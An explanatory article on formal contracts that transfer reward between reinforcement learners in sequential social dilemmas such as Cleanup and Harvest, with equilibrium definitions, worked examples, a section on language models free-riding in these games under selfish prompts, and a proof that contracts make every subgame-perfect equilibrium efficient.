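# Formal contracts between reinforcement learners in sequential social dilemmas

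## Social dilemmas that unfold over time

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs (agents) learn by trial and error in the same environment, each adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. If each agent learns only from its own reward, the group can end up with less than it would have gained by cooperating. An environment where this happens through many small decisions, rather than a single choice between cooperating and defecting, is called a sequential social dilemma. One proposed solution is formal contracts, which move reward between agents according to what they do. Much of the research on these dilemmas, including work on contracts, uses two games called Cleanup and Harvest.

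### Cleanup

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, put five agents on a grid with an orchard in one part and a river in another. Eating an apple brings a reward of 1, and nothing else in the game brings any. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at every time step, until it covers 40% of the water. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and at the 40% mark they stop growing altogether. Every episode starts with the river in that condition, so nobody eats until somebody has walked over and cleared some of the waste with a cleaning beam. That work earns nothing. (The paper's appendix gives the chance of a new apple as 0.125x, where x is the river's saturation with waste, which would have apples thriving on filth. The main text has it the other way round, and the main text must be right.)

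In Cleanup, cleaning the river makes apples grow in an orchard some distance away, where any agent can pick them. As long as someone else cleans, an agent earns more by staying in the orchard. A self-interested agent learns this and spends less and less time at the river, and once all five do the same, the apples run out. Hughes and colleagues used A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train agents only on their own rewards. These agents did not reach a good collective outcome in either Cleanup or Harvest.

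People have the same difficulty under some conditions, so it does not come only from the learning algorithms. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 120 participants play Cleanup in groups of five. Groups cleaned much more, and earned more, when each player had a distinct colour and everyone could see who had contributed recently. When the players all looked alike, cleaning fell to a low level.

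One family of remedies changes the agents' objectives. In the 2018 experiments, agents penalised for earning more than the others settled into a pattern where two of the five consistently did the cleaning, and the group's return was high. This worked only when most of the group had the penalty, since agents with it are easy to exploit. Contracts leave the agents selfish but change how much reward selfish behaviour earns.

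### Harvest

In Harvest, agents have to limit how many apples they pick, whereas in Cleanup they have to stop picking apples to clean a river. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced Harvest as the "commons game". Apples grow in patches, and an empty spot grows a new apple faster when other apples are nearby. Once agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode.

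In the 2018 version, an empty spot regrows an apple at each step with probability 0.05 if three or more apples stand within two squares of it, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and 0 if there are none. The average wait for a new apple in the first three cases is therefore 20, 50 and 200 steps respectively, in an episode of 1,000 steps. An agent that eats an apple gets all of it immediately, while the slower regrowth affects everyone later. Leibo, Dueñez-Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, use still lower probabilities (0.025, 0.005 and 0.001). They point out that an agent alone has no reason to take the last apple of a patch, except near the end of the episode, but an agent among others has a reason to take it before one of them does.

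Perolat and colleagues observed this during training. A single agent learned restraint and came close to the best possible policy. A group did well for about 900 episodes, while the agents were still unskilled and moved partly at random. Once they became good at finding dense patches, they used up the apples halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as they had at the very start of training, when they acted randomly.

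Returns later recovered to slightly above the starting level because the agents learned to remove rivals rather than to restrain themselves. Agents in this version have a beam that takes a rival out of play for 25 steps, and using it left fewer agents competing for the apples at any one time. With the beam disabled, the agents learned much less sustainable policies.

### Markov games and welfare

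Whether contracts can repair these outcomes is partly a mathematical question, and it needs exact terms. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, state theirs for a Markov game, which is an environment with states in which several agents act at once, each with its own reward. A Markov game with $n$ agents has these parts:

- a set of states $S$, with a starting state $s_0$ (in Cleanup, a state records where every agent, apple and piece of waste is);
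- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$, so that a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists what everybody does in one step;
- a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state once the current state and the joint action are known;
- a reward $R_i(s, a)$ for each agent, never larger in size than some fixed number $R_{\max}$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, by which a reward loses value for every step of delay.

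A policy $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. Write $\pi$ for the whole set of policies, one per agent. The value of $\pi$ to agent $i$, starting from state $s$, is the discounted reward that the agent can expect:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

Because rewards stay within $R_{\max}$, no value can exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which limits how much an agent could gain by misbehaving.

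Welfare is the sum of all the agents' values, $W^{\pi}(s) = \sum_i V_i^{\pi}(s)$, and a set of policies is jointly optimal if it maximizes welfare. Welfare does not depend on how value is divided among the agents. In Cleanup, a jointly optimal set of policies may well keep some agents at the river for the whole episode while the rest eat, which gives the cleaners a strong incentive to stop cleaning.

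One remedy is to train every agent on the sum of all agents' rewards. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced *SocialJax*, a suite of nine such environments, and trained the same algorithm on individual rewards and on a common reward. Training on individual rewards often led to lower returns, which is decent evidence that incentives, and not only the difficulty of the games, cause the poor results. But with a common reward, an agent is also rewarded for work that others did, and the larger the group, the harder it becomes for an agent to tell what its own actions contributed. Hughes and colleagues add that in realistic settings the designer may not have access to everyone's rewards, for example because of privacy.

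The definition above also idealises the games slightly by letting a policy depend on the full state, whereas agents in Cleanup and Harvest see only the part of the grid around them.

Not every Markov game is a dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, worked out a test for two players, and the 2018 paper extended it to any number. It starts from two groups of policies, cooperating and defecting. Let $C(x)$ be the average return of a cooperator when $x$ of its fellow players cooperate, and $D(x)$ the average return of a defector in the same company. The game is a sequential social dilemma if:

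- everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect, $C(n-1) > D(0)$;
- a cooperator does better among cooperators than alone among defectors, $C(n-1) > C(0)$;
- defecting beats cooperating, $D(x) > C(x)$, when few others cooperate ("fear"), or when many do ("greed"), or in both cases.

These returns can't be calculated by hand for a game like Cleanup, so Hughes and colleagues estimated them by training agents in modified versions of the games. They made free-riders in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean, and cooperators in Harvest by stopping some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. Both games qualified as sequential social dilemmas. The contracting experiments use simplified versions of both games and a looser definition, under which a sequential social dilemma is any Markov game in which self-interested policies bring less total reward than cooperation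 would.

### Equilibrium and empty threats

"Self-interested policies" needs a definition too. The usual one is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. In symbols, for every agent $i$ and every other policy $\pi_i'$ that it might adopt,

$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})}(s_0),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the others, which stay as they were.

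The inequality applies only to play from the starting state, so it puts no condition on what a policy would do in states the agents never reach. This allows equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. A toy version of Cleanup illustrates this. It has two agents, A and B, and a river that is either clean or dirty. If at least one agent cleans, the river is clean at the next step; otherwise it is dirty. Apples are available only while the river is clean, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for eating one. Agents also have the fining beam of the 2018 game, which reduces the reward of the agent that fires it by 1 and that of the agent it hits by 50. The river starts clean.

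Now suppose B cleans at every step, whatever happens, while A eats when the river is clean and fines B when the river is dirty. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A eats an apple at every step and could not do better. B earns nothing, but if it stops to eat, it gains 1 now and loses 50 at the next step, when the river is dirty and A fines it. B therefore keeps cleaning unless it gives almost no weight to the future (a $\gamma$ of 0.02 or less), and A never has to fine it.

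The threat sustains the equilibrium only because the river never gets dirty, so A never has to carry it out. If the river did get dirty, B's policy would be to clean it anyway, and it would be clean at the next step whether or not A fired. Firing would reduce A's reward by 1 with no benefit, so A would do better not to fire. If B took this into account, it would clean only when the river was dirty and eat whenever it was clean.

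A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases. It is a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone in any state, including states the agents never reach. Formally, the inequality must hold for every state $s$ in place of $s_0$. A's threat violates this condition when the river is dirty. The alternative, in which both eat when the river is clean and only B cleans when it is dirty, satisfies the condition in both states.

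The stronger notion matters for contracts because a contract works largely through what would happen if an agent broke it. A guarantee about outcomes means little if it relies on penalties or refusals that the agents would not go through with when the time came.

Haupt and colleagues note that because the policies here depend only on the current state, subgame-perfect equilibrium coincides with what economists call Markov perfect equilibrium. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain cooperation by remembering who defected last time and defecting in response. A policy that reads only the current state cannot do this unless the state still carries some trace of the defection. Even then, the trace may not identify the defector. For example, players can tell from a dirty river that too little cleaning was done, but not who failed to clean.

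### Language models in the same games

The experiments so far, most of them done years ago, used agents that learned from scratch. In the October 2026 preprint *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues tested eight recent language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, on versions of both games. Each team consisted of five copies of one model and played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. The researchers repeated this with three different maps and sets of rules per game. They also hid some of the rules, so in their version of Cleanup agents had to find out which pairs of tools, picked up in which order, would clear which kind of waste. Agents kept notes from one trial to the next but could not talk to each other, so none could offer to pay another to clean.

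With nearly every model, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. This could be free-riding, but a team may also do well to let two members specialise, so the paper also counts the total waste the team cleared. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept up both their cleaning and their returns, which looks like division of labour. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which looks like free-riding. In one trial, a copy of GPT-6-Luna ate 39 apples without going near the river, while another copy cleared 49 cells of waste and ate no apples. The same model wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

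The prompt told every agent that only the apples it ate itself would count, so these runs are weak evidence of how the models behave when nobody has set them a selfish goal. Three maps per game is also a small sample. But the runs do show that much more capable agents, given the incentives of Cleanup, still drift towards the behaviour those incentives reward.

In this version of Cleanup, the researchers told some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. They found greed (an incentive not to clean when others do) but no fear (an incentive not to clean when nobody else does). A lone cleaner among four selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent in a team with no cleaners, because nothing grows without a cleaner. Somebody therefore has a selfish reason to clean, and the conflict is over who does it.

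Teams did worse in Harvest, and none kept its orchard alive to the end of a trial. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, averaging 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for the rest. Most of the rest barely beat a script that eats every apple as soon as it can. Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial but began to die sooner after that, as its copies concluded that the others would strip the patches anyway.

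The researchers also mixed five different models in one team. In Cleanup, Claude kept cleaning after noticing that another agent never did. The team did well, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In Harvest, where one agent's restraint just leaves more for the other four, Claude stopped holding back and wrote in one of its notes that "leaving apples there to regrow is futile."

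## What a formal contract is and how it enters the game

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), the conference version of the paper that introduced formal contracts, uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how a contract works. Two agents, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is A's reward and the second is B's.

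| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A gets 1 more by defecting, whatever B does (0 instead of −1 if B cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if B defects). The same is true for B, so both defect and each gets −2, although each would get −1 if both cooperated.

### A fine for defecting

Now suppose the agents have a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other agent 1.5. If A cooperates and B defects, A gets −3 from the game and 1.5 from B, for a total of −1.5. B gets 0 from the game and pays 1.5, so B's total is also −1.5. If both defect, the two payments cancel, and if both cooperate, nobody pays.

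| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **A defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does, so it is a dominant action, and mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium. Any fine $f$ above 1, the amount an agent gained by defecting in the original game, makes cooperation dominant. Against a cooperator, an agent gets −1 by cooperating and $0 - f$ by defecting. Against a defector, it gets $-3 + f$ by cooperating and −2 by defecting.

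The agents also need an incentive to accept this contract. If either refuses it, they play the original game and get −2 each. If both accept, they cooperate and get −1 each. Accepting is therefore better for an agent if the other accepts, and makes no difference if the other refuses.

Each agent would prefer a contract that fined only the other. Suppose B pays 1.5 for defecting and A pays nothing. A then defects, as before. B gets −3 by cooperating and −3.5 by defecting, so it cooperates, and A ends up with 0 and B with −3. But B can get −2 by refusing the contract, so it will refuse unless A offers it something extra for signing.

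### Contracts and contract spaces

In a Markov game, a contract needs to cover more than four outcomes. Christoffersen and colleagues define it as a function $\theta$ that gives, for every state $s$ and joint action $a$, one number per agent:

$$\theta(s, a) = \big(\theta_1(s,a), \dots, \theta_n(s,a)\big), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i(s,a) = 0.$$

If $\theta_i(s,a)$ is positive, agent $i$ receives that much reward in that step, and if it is negative, agent $i$ loses that much. The contract also includes a signing payment, $\theta(\text{acc})$, which the agents make once, when they accept the contract, regardless of what happens later. The signing payments must also sum to zero.

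In the prisoner's dilemma, with A listed first, the contract has $\theta(C, D) = (1.5, -1.5)$ and $\theta(D, C) = (-1.5, 1.5)$. All other transfers, including the signing payment, are zero. If the contract added a signing payment of 0.4 from B to A, both would still cooperate, because B would already have transferred the 0.4 and no later action could recover it. A would end up with −0.6 and B with −1.4, and both would still prefer this to −2. A signing payment can thus change how the gain from cooperation is divided without changing the incentives to cooperate.

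Because the transfers sum to zero, a contract does not change welfare for any given behaviour. Each cell has the same total in both tables above: −2 when both cooperate, −3 when one does, and −4 when neither does. A contract can therefore raise welfare only by changing how the agents behave.

The contract space, written $\Theta$, is the set of contracts that the proposer may choose from. It could hold a single contract, such as the fine of 1.5, or every function that fits the definition. In the Cleanup experiments of *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, the contracts in $\Theta$ differ only in one number, the payment for removing a piece of waste. The designer picks $\Theta$ before any agent proposes a contract, and the agents cannot agree to a contract outside it. The later journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement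 learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), repeats the central claim that a rich enough contract space makes every subgame-perfect equilibrium efficient.

### The contract-augmented game

So far the proposal and the vote have stood outside the game. To study them with the same tools as the rest, Christoffersen and colleagues build them into a larger Markov game, the contract-augmented game. Each of its states is a pair. The first entry is either the name of the proposer, while the agents are still negotiating, or a state of the original game. The second entry is the contract in question, or 0 if there is none. This gives four kinds of state:

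- $(i, 0)$, proposing: agent $i$ is about to choose a contract from $\Theta$;
- $(i, \theta)$, voting: agent $i$ has proposed $\theta$, and the agents accept or refuse it;
- $(s, 0)$, play without a contract: the original game is in state $s$;
- $(s, \theta)$, play under a contract: the original game is in state $s$, and $\theta$ is in force.

The agents need extra actions for the two new stages, so each agent's action set grows from $A_i$ to $A_i \cup \Theta \cup \{\text{acc}\}$. An agent can act as before, propose a contract, or accept one. In a voting state, any action other than acc counts as a refusal.

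The game starts in $(i, 0)$. Agent $i$ names a contract $\theta$, the other agents' actions have no effect, and the next state is $(i, \theta)$. Then everyone votes, the proposer included. If all of them choose acc, play begins in $(s_0, \theta)$, and if even one does not, it begins in $(s_0, 0)$. From there the original transition function $T$ moves the first entry from state to state exactly as it did before, and the second entry stays as it is. A refused offer leads to no counter-offer, and a contract in force stays in force to the end. (An appendix to the paper defines a more general version, with repeated proposals and several proposers.)

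The rewards change in two places:

$$R'\big((s, \theta), a\big) = R(s, a) + \theta(s, a), \qquad R'\big((i, \theta), \text{acc}\big) = \theta(\text{acc}).$$

The signing payment is made when every agent accepts the contract. During play, each agent gets its usual reward plus or minus the transfer for that step. Proposing or refusing a contract brings no reward in itself.

From these rules one can read off when an agent should accept. Write $V_j(s_0, \theta)$ for what agent $j$ expects from play under the contract and $V_j(s_0, 0)$ for its rejection value, which is what it expects from the original game if the contract fails. If the others accept, agent $j$ gains by accepting when

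$$\theta_j(\text{acc}) + \gamma V_j(s_0, \theta) > \gamma V_j(s_0, 0).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ appears on both sides because play starts one step after the vote, whichever way the vote goes. The rejection value depends on how the agents would play without a contract, so the agents lose little from a failed negotiation in a game where they already do fairly well on their own.

The result is still a Markov game, so value and equilibrium are defined as before, and standard learning algorithms can run on it. Because the contract is part of the state, an agent's policy can prescribe different behaviour under different contracts, and it must prescribe behaviour for every contract in $\Theta$, including those that nobody ever proposes.

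Christoffersen and colleagues give an example of an empty threat in Cleanup. One agent's policy is never to clean, even under a contract that would make cleaning worth its while, so another agent has no reason to propose that contract. The two policies can form a Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame-perfect one, because the first agent would rather clean and take the payment if the contract came into force.

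### An episode of Cleanup

The Cleanup contract in the paper pays an agent a fixed amount $p$, between 0 and 0.2, for each piece of waste it removes. The other agents share the cost equally. If $w_i$ is the number of pieces that agent $i$ removes in a step, the transfer to agent $i$ is

$$\theta_i(s, a) = p\left(w_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} w_j\right).$$

In an example with four agents, A to D, the river starts out too dirty for apples to grow, as in the 2018 version of the game.

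At the start of the episode, A proposes a contract with $p = 0.15$ and no signing payment. All four accept, and the game proper starts with this contract in force.

B walks to the river and removes a piece of waste. In the original game this would have earned it nothing. Under the contract it gets 0.15, and A, C and D lose 0.05 each. There are still no apples, so for the moment these three are worse off than without the contract.

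Once B has reduced the waste enough, apples appear. In a later step, A eats one while B removes another piece of waste. A gets $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$, B gets 0.15, and C and D each get −0.05. The four rewards add up to 1, the value of the apple.

C then joins B at the river, and each removes a piece in the same step. B and C each receive 0.15 for their own piece and pay 0.05 towards the other's, for a net gain of 0.10. A and D each pay 0.05 per piece and so lose 0.10.

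B and C are free to leave the river. In an invented example, an agent at the river removes a piece every other step and earns 0.075 per step. If the orchard is so bare or crowded that an agent there finds an apple only every 20 steps, picking earns 0.05 per step, so cleaning earns more. If the wait falls to 10 steps, picking earns 0.1 per step, and the cleaner has a reason to leave. A payment far below the value of an apple can therefore be enough to keep an agent at the river, at least while apples are hard to find.

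The payment is also immediate, which matters because the learners discount future rewards. The paper uses episodes of 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, at which an apple eaten 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of an apple eaten now. An agent that cleaned only to eat more apples later would therefore undervalue cleaning, and it would also have to share the apples with the other agents.

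A, C and D have reason to accept because the contract can leave them better off. Suppose B removes 200 pieces over the episode and the other three remove none. Each of the three pays 10 in total, and B earns 30. If A eats 60 apples, it keeps 50 after paying B, whereas it would get almost nothing if the river stayed dirty. These totals are also invented and leave out discounting. D might prefer to let A and C pay while it eats for free, but it cannot get this by refusing, because a single refusal cancels the contract for everyone.

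### Why nobody can break a contract

B could also have accepted the contract and stayed away from the river. It would have received no payments, but it would not have violated the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that has signed can still defect, and it then pays 1.5. A formal contract lowers the reward for some actions and raises it for others, but it forbids none.

The payer also cannot default, because the environment makes the transfer in the same step as the action by changing the reward that each agent receives. Christoffersen and colleagues write that "there is no concept of 'breaking' a contract". B can therefore clean without trusting A to pay afterwards, and A does not have to pay in advance and hope that B will clean.

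All of this assumes that someone can enforce the contract. Christoffersen's thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, describes contracting as software infrastructure that agents use to precommit to changed incentives. Whoever runs that software must be able to observe what the contract depends on and change every agent's reward.

### Gifting

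An older way to let selfish agents pay each other is gifting, which Lupu and Precup introduced in 2020. At any step, an agent may hand over some of its own reward. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, analysed a version in which each agent chooses a gift $g_i$, possibly zero, together with its action, and the others divide the gift equally. Agent $i$'s reward then changes by

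$$-g_i + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j.$$

Gifting uses the transfer from the Cleanup contract with the signs reversed, and the amount paid still equals the amount received. But an agent that gifts chooses how much to give at every step, without a prior commitment, while under the contract its payment depends on what others do, by a rule it accepted beforehand.

In a game played only once, an agent that gives $g_i$ therefore ends up with exactly $g_i$ less than if it had taken the same action and given nothing, whatever the others do. Wang and colleagues conclude that no agent gives anything in equilibrium, and that the pure-strategy Nash equilibria (those in which nobody randomises) are the same as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both agents still defect. The argument extends to equilibria in which agents randomise, since no agent assigns positive probability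 to an action that is worse in every case.

Letting agents make gifts after the game instead of before it does not help. Christoffersen and colleagues added such a step in their own tests with the prisoner's dilemma. An agent can then see whether the other cooperated and reward it, but the other has already chosen, so a selfish agent gains nothing by paying.

When a game has several equilibria, gifting can still influence which one learners reach. In Stag Hunt, two agents that hunt together get 2 each, and an agent that forages gets 1 whatever the other does. In the medium-risk version, an agent that hunts alone loses 6. Hunting together is already an equilibrium, but trying it is risky. With gifting, the share of training runs that ended with both agents hunting rose from 8.6% to 21.4%. The prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium, so gifting cannot lead learners to one.

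Christoffersen and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues as showing that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria at all. That claim is broader than the proof, which covers only one-shot games, and Cleanup is not one. Wang and colleagues say that in repeated games, gifting can create new equilibria in which one agent's behaviour depends on whether it has received a gift. For example, A might keep giving gifts and B might keep cleaning for as long as the other does its part, provided that each can tell what the other has been doing.

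The contrast with contracts still holds in a weaker form. If every agent ignores gifts when it decides how to act, giving only lowers the giver's reward, so nobody gives. Every equilibrium of the original game therefore remains an equilibrium after the designer adds gifting, including the one with a polluted river and no apples. At best, gifting adds good equilibria without removing the bad ones, whereas contracts are claimed to remove them.

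### Commitments to particular actions

Agents can also make binding promises about their actions without transferring any reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, tried this in a three-player game where each player starts with five chips. On its turn, a player gives a chip to another player or discards it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and tied players share it. Giving a rival a chip only helps that rival, so ordinary learners discard all their chips and each get a third of the prize. Two players who exchanged chips would each get half, but neither can trust the other to reciprocate.

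The researchers gave the agents a separate channel for agreements. At every step, each agent can propose a deal by naming a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself, or it can make no offer. If two agents propose the same deal, the environment enforces it by blocking all their other actions. When two agents with this ability played against one without it, the two consistently shared the prize.

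In a milder version, an agent had six steps to do what it had promised and lost 1 unit of reward if it failed, so agents could break these contracts and sometimes did. The penalty went to nobody, so breaking a contract destroyed reward that a formal contract would have transferred to another agent. Learning was also harder, because agents act more or less at random early in training, break most of the contracts they sign, and learn not to sign any. To prevent this, the researchers made pairs of agents without a contract propose a randomly chosen one at least half the time.

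Promises of this kind suit the chip game because each player has something the other wants. Christoffersen and colleagues object that agents will sign them only if every party gains in the original rewards, so nobody would agree to clean the river in Cleanup. That is right if one agent does all the cleaning, since it would give up apples and get none in return. The objection is less clearly right if agents promise to take turns cleaning, because all of them may be better off than with no apples. But taking turns means a lot of walking between river and orchard, so welfare may well be highest when the same agent cleans throughout. That agent would gain from signing only if the others gave it some of their reward.

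The other difficulty is that cleaning the river takes a long series of small moves: walking there, turning to face the waste, firing the beam. A promise to take one step to the left isn't useful. Before agents could promise to clean, the designer would have to program a cleaning routine for them to commit to. Hughes and colleagues expected this problem, and wrote that deals over specific actions are probably too fine-grained for larger grid worlds. They suggested, among other things, basing contracts on a simplified description of the environment's state. A payment per piece of waste removed is close to that, and it lets the cleaner learn for itself how to remove the waste.

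## The theorem that every equilibrium is efficient, and its proof

Theorem 3.1 in the 2023 text of *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* formalizes the claim that contracts remove a game's bad equilibria if the proposer has enough contracts to choose from.

### What the theorem covers

Take any Markov game in which no agent's reward for a single step exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, and add the proposal and the vote. By Theorem 3.1, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this contract-augmented game is jointly optimal. The theorem has four conditions:

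- Full observation: every agent sees the whole state, and a contract can depend on the state and on everybody's actions.
- One proposer: a single agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.
- Unanimous consent: the contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it.
- A rich contract space: $\Theta$ contains every contract whose transfers are at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size.

The most that an agent can earn from the original game is $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, written $H$ from here on. If an apple is worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, as in the Cleanup experiments, $H$ is 100, so the contract space includes contracts that take 100 apples' worth of reward from an agent for one wrong move.

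The theorem is strong because it covers every equilibrium. A game can have both good and bad equilibria, and learners may settle into either, so knowing only that an efficient equilibrium exists would help much less. Economists often aim for this weaker result. *Contractual Chains*, a study of people who can contract only with their neighbours in a network, counts a set of contracting rules as successful if, for every game and every network, there is an equilibrium with efficient actions. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players commit to payments in small steps, and a player who stops too early triggers an equilibrium that punishes it. A lemma there shows how to extend a suitable series of commitments to a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This also proves only existence, so the same game may have worse equilibria.

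Stronger results are possible when people act in stages. In *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Moore and Repullo (1988) asked which rules for choosing outcomes a designer can implement through a staged game, meaning that the game's equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes the rule picks. They concluded that three stages are enough to implement almost any rule in settings with at least one private good. Transferable reward serves as a private good in the contracting game, so it isn't surprising that a proposal and a vote could achieve a lot, although whether these two stages do so needs its own proof.

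Christoffersen's thesis also makes the claim for all subgame-perfect equilibria. The 2024 journal version by Haupt and colleagues adds a result for narrower contract spaces. It shows that richer spaces lead to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the state.

### The most a proposer can earn

The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The proposer has to leave the other agents enough that they accept, and it keeps the rest, so it wants the total reward to be as large as possible. This is close to the Coase theorem in economics, according to which people who can bargain freely and enforce their bargains reach an efficient outcome.

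Let $i$ be the proposer, $W^*$ the highest welfare that any set of policies can reach from the starting state $s_0$, and $r_j$ agent $j$'s rejection value. For now, we measure everything from the first step of play and include signing payments in each agent's earnings.

An agent that expects less than $r_j$ from a contract can refuse it. In equilibrium, every agent other than the proposer therefore earns at least its rejection value. All the agents together earn at most $W^*$, because transfers cancel out. What remains for the proposer is at most

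$$W^* - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

This limit holds for every contract the proposer could offer, whether or not the others accept it. If the proposer earns exactly this amount, welfare must equal $W^*$, since a smaller total would leave less for the proposer, and each of the other agents must earn exactly its rejection value.

It is therefore enough to show that the proposer earns the full amount in every equilibrium. This requires the contract space to contain a contract that gives the proposer that amount.

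### The forcing contract

The proof uses a forcing contract, the economics term for a contract whose transfers make agents choose one particular course of action. The construction starts from a set of policies $\pi^*$ that maximises welfare. Finding $\pi^*$ is a problem for a single planner who controls all the agents, and with finitely many states and actions, such a planner always has a deterministic optimal policy. So $\pi^*$ can be chosen to specify one action for each agent in each state, and anyone who sees the state and the actions can tell who has deviated.

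The forcing contract transfers no reward while everyone follows $\pi^*$. It fines an agent for taking any other action, and the published proof sets the fine at $H$. In Cleanup, if $\pi^*$ sent two agents to the river and three to the orchard, the contract would fine a cleaner for leaving to eat, an eater for coming to help clean, and any agent for stepping left when $\pi^*$ has it step right. This leaves the agents much less freedom than a payment per piece of waste cleaned does.

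Under this contract, an agent sent to the river may earn less than its rejection value, and one in the orchard may earn much more. The signing payments correct for this. Let $V_j^*$ be what agent $j$ earns from the original rewards if everyone follows $\pi^*$. Each agent other than the proposer receives

$$\theta_j(\text{acc}) = \gamma\,(r_j - V_j^*).$$

The payment is positive for an agent that would otherwise lose by accepting the contract, and negative for one that would gain. The factor $\gamma$ appears because the agents exchange signing payments one step before play begins. With this payment, agent $j$ gets exactly $r_j$, measured from the first step of play.

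The proposer pays or receives the balance, so that the signing payments sum to zero. Its total is then

$$V_i^* + \sum_{j \neq i} (V_j^* - r_j) = W^* - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j,$$

because $V_i^*$ and the other agents' $V_j^*$ add up to $W^*$. This is the limit on what the proposer can earn.

An inefficient equilibrium would then be impossible, because the proposer would earn less than the limit and could gain by offering the forcing contract instead. This reasoning also covers equilibria in which the proposer makes a useless offer or one it knows the others will refuse.

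To write this contract, a proposer needs to know the optimal policies, what each agent earns under them, and what each would earn without a contract. The theorem has no separate condition for this knowledge because it is implied by equilibrium, in which every agent responds as well as possible to what the others actually do. Trained agents, however, have to learn all of it from experience.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a signing payment

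In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let A be the proposer and B the responder, and ignore the discounting between the vote and the game. Mutual defection gives each agent a rejection value of −2. Mutual cooperation gives the highest possible welfare, −2, with −1 for each agent. A can therefore earn at most $-2 - (-2) = 0$.

A achieves this by combining the fine of 1.5 for defecting with a signing payment. If B pays A 1 when they sign, the rewards are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

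| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0, −2 | −0.5, −2.5 |
| **A defects** | −0.5, −2.5 | −1, −3 |

Each agent still does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both cooperate and the payoffs are (0, −2). A gets its best payoff from the original game, the one for defecting while B cooperates. B gets −2, its rejection value. Welfare rises from −4 to −2, and A gets the whole gain.

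If A asked for 1.1, B would end up with −2.1 and would refuse. If A asked for 0.9, B would end up with −1.9 and would prefer to accept. At exactly 1, B is indifferent, so the equilibrium conditions allow it to accept or refuse. The proof therefore has to rule out refusal in that case.

### Why an indifferent agent must accept

Suppose B agrees to pay any amount below 1 but refuses to pay exactly 1. A can ask for 0.9 and end up with −0.1, or ask for 0.99 and end up with −0.01. For any amount below 1, A would do better by asking for slightly more, but if it asks for 1, B refuses and A gets −2. So A has no best offer. An equilibrium requires every agent to play a best response, so no equilibrium includes this policy of B's.

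A also has no best offer if B accepts a payment of 1 only some of the time. If B accepts with probability 0.9, A expects $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-2) = -0.2$ from asking for 1. A does better by asking for 0.9, better still by asking for 0.99, and so on. In this game, B's policy can be part of an equilibrium only if it accepts the full payment of 1 with certainty.

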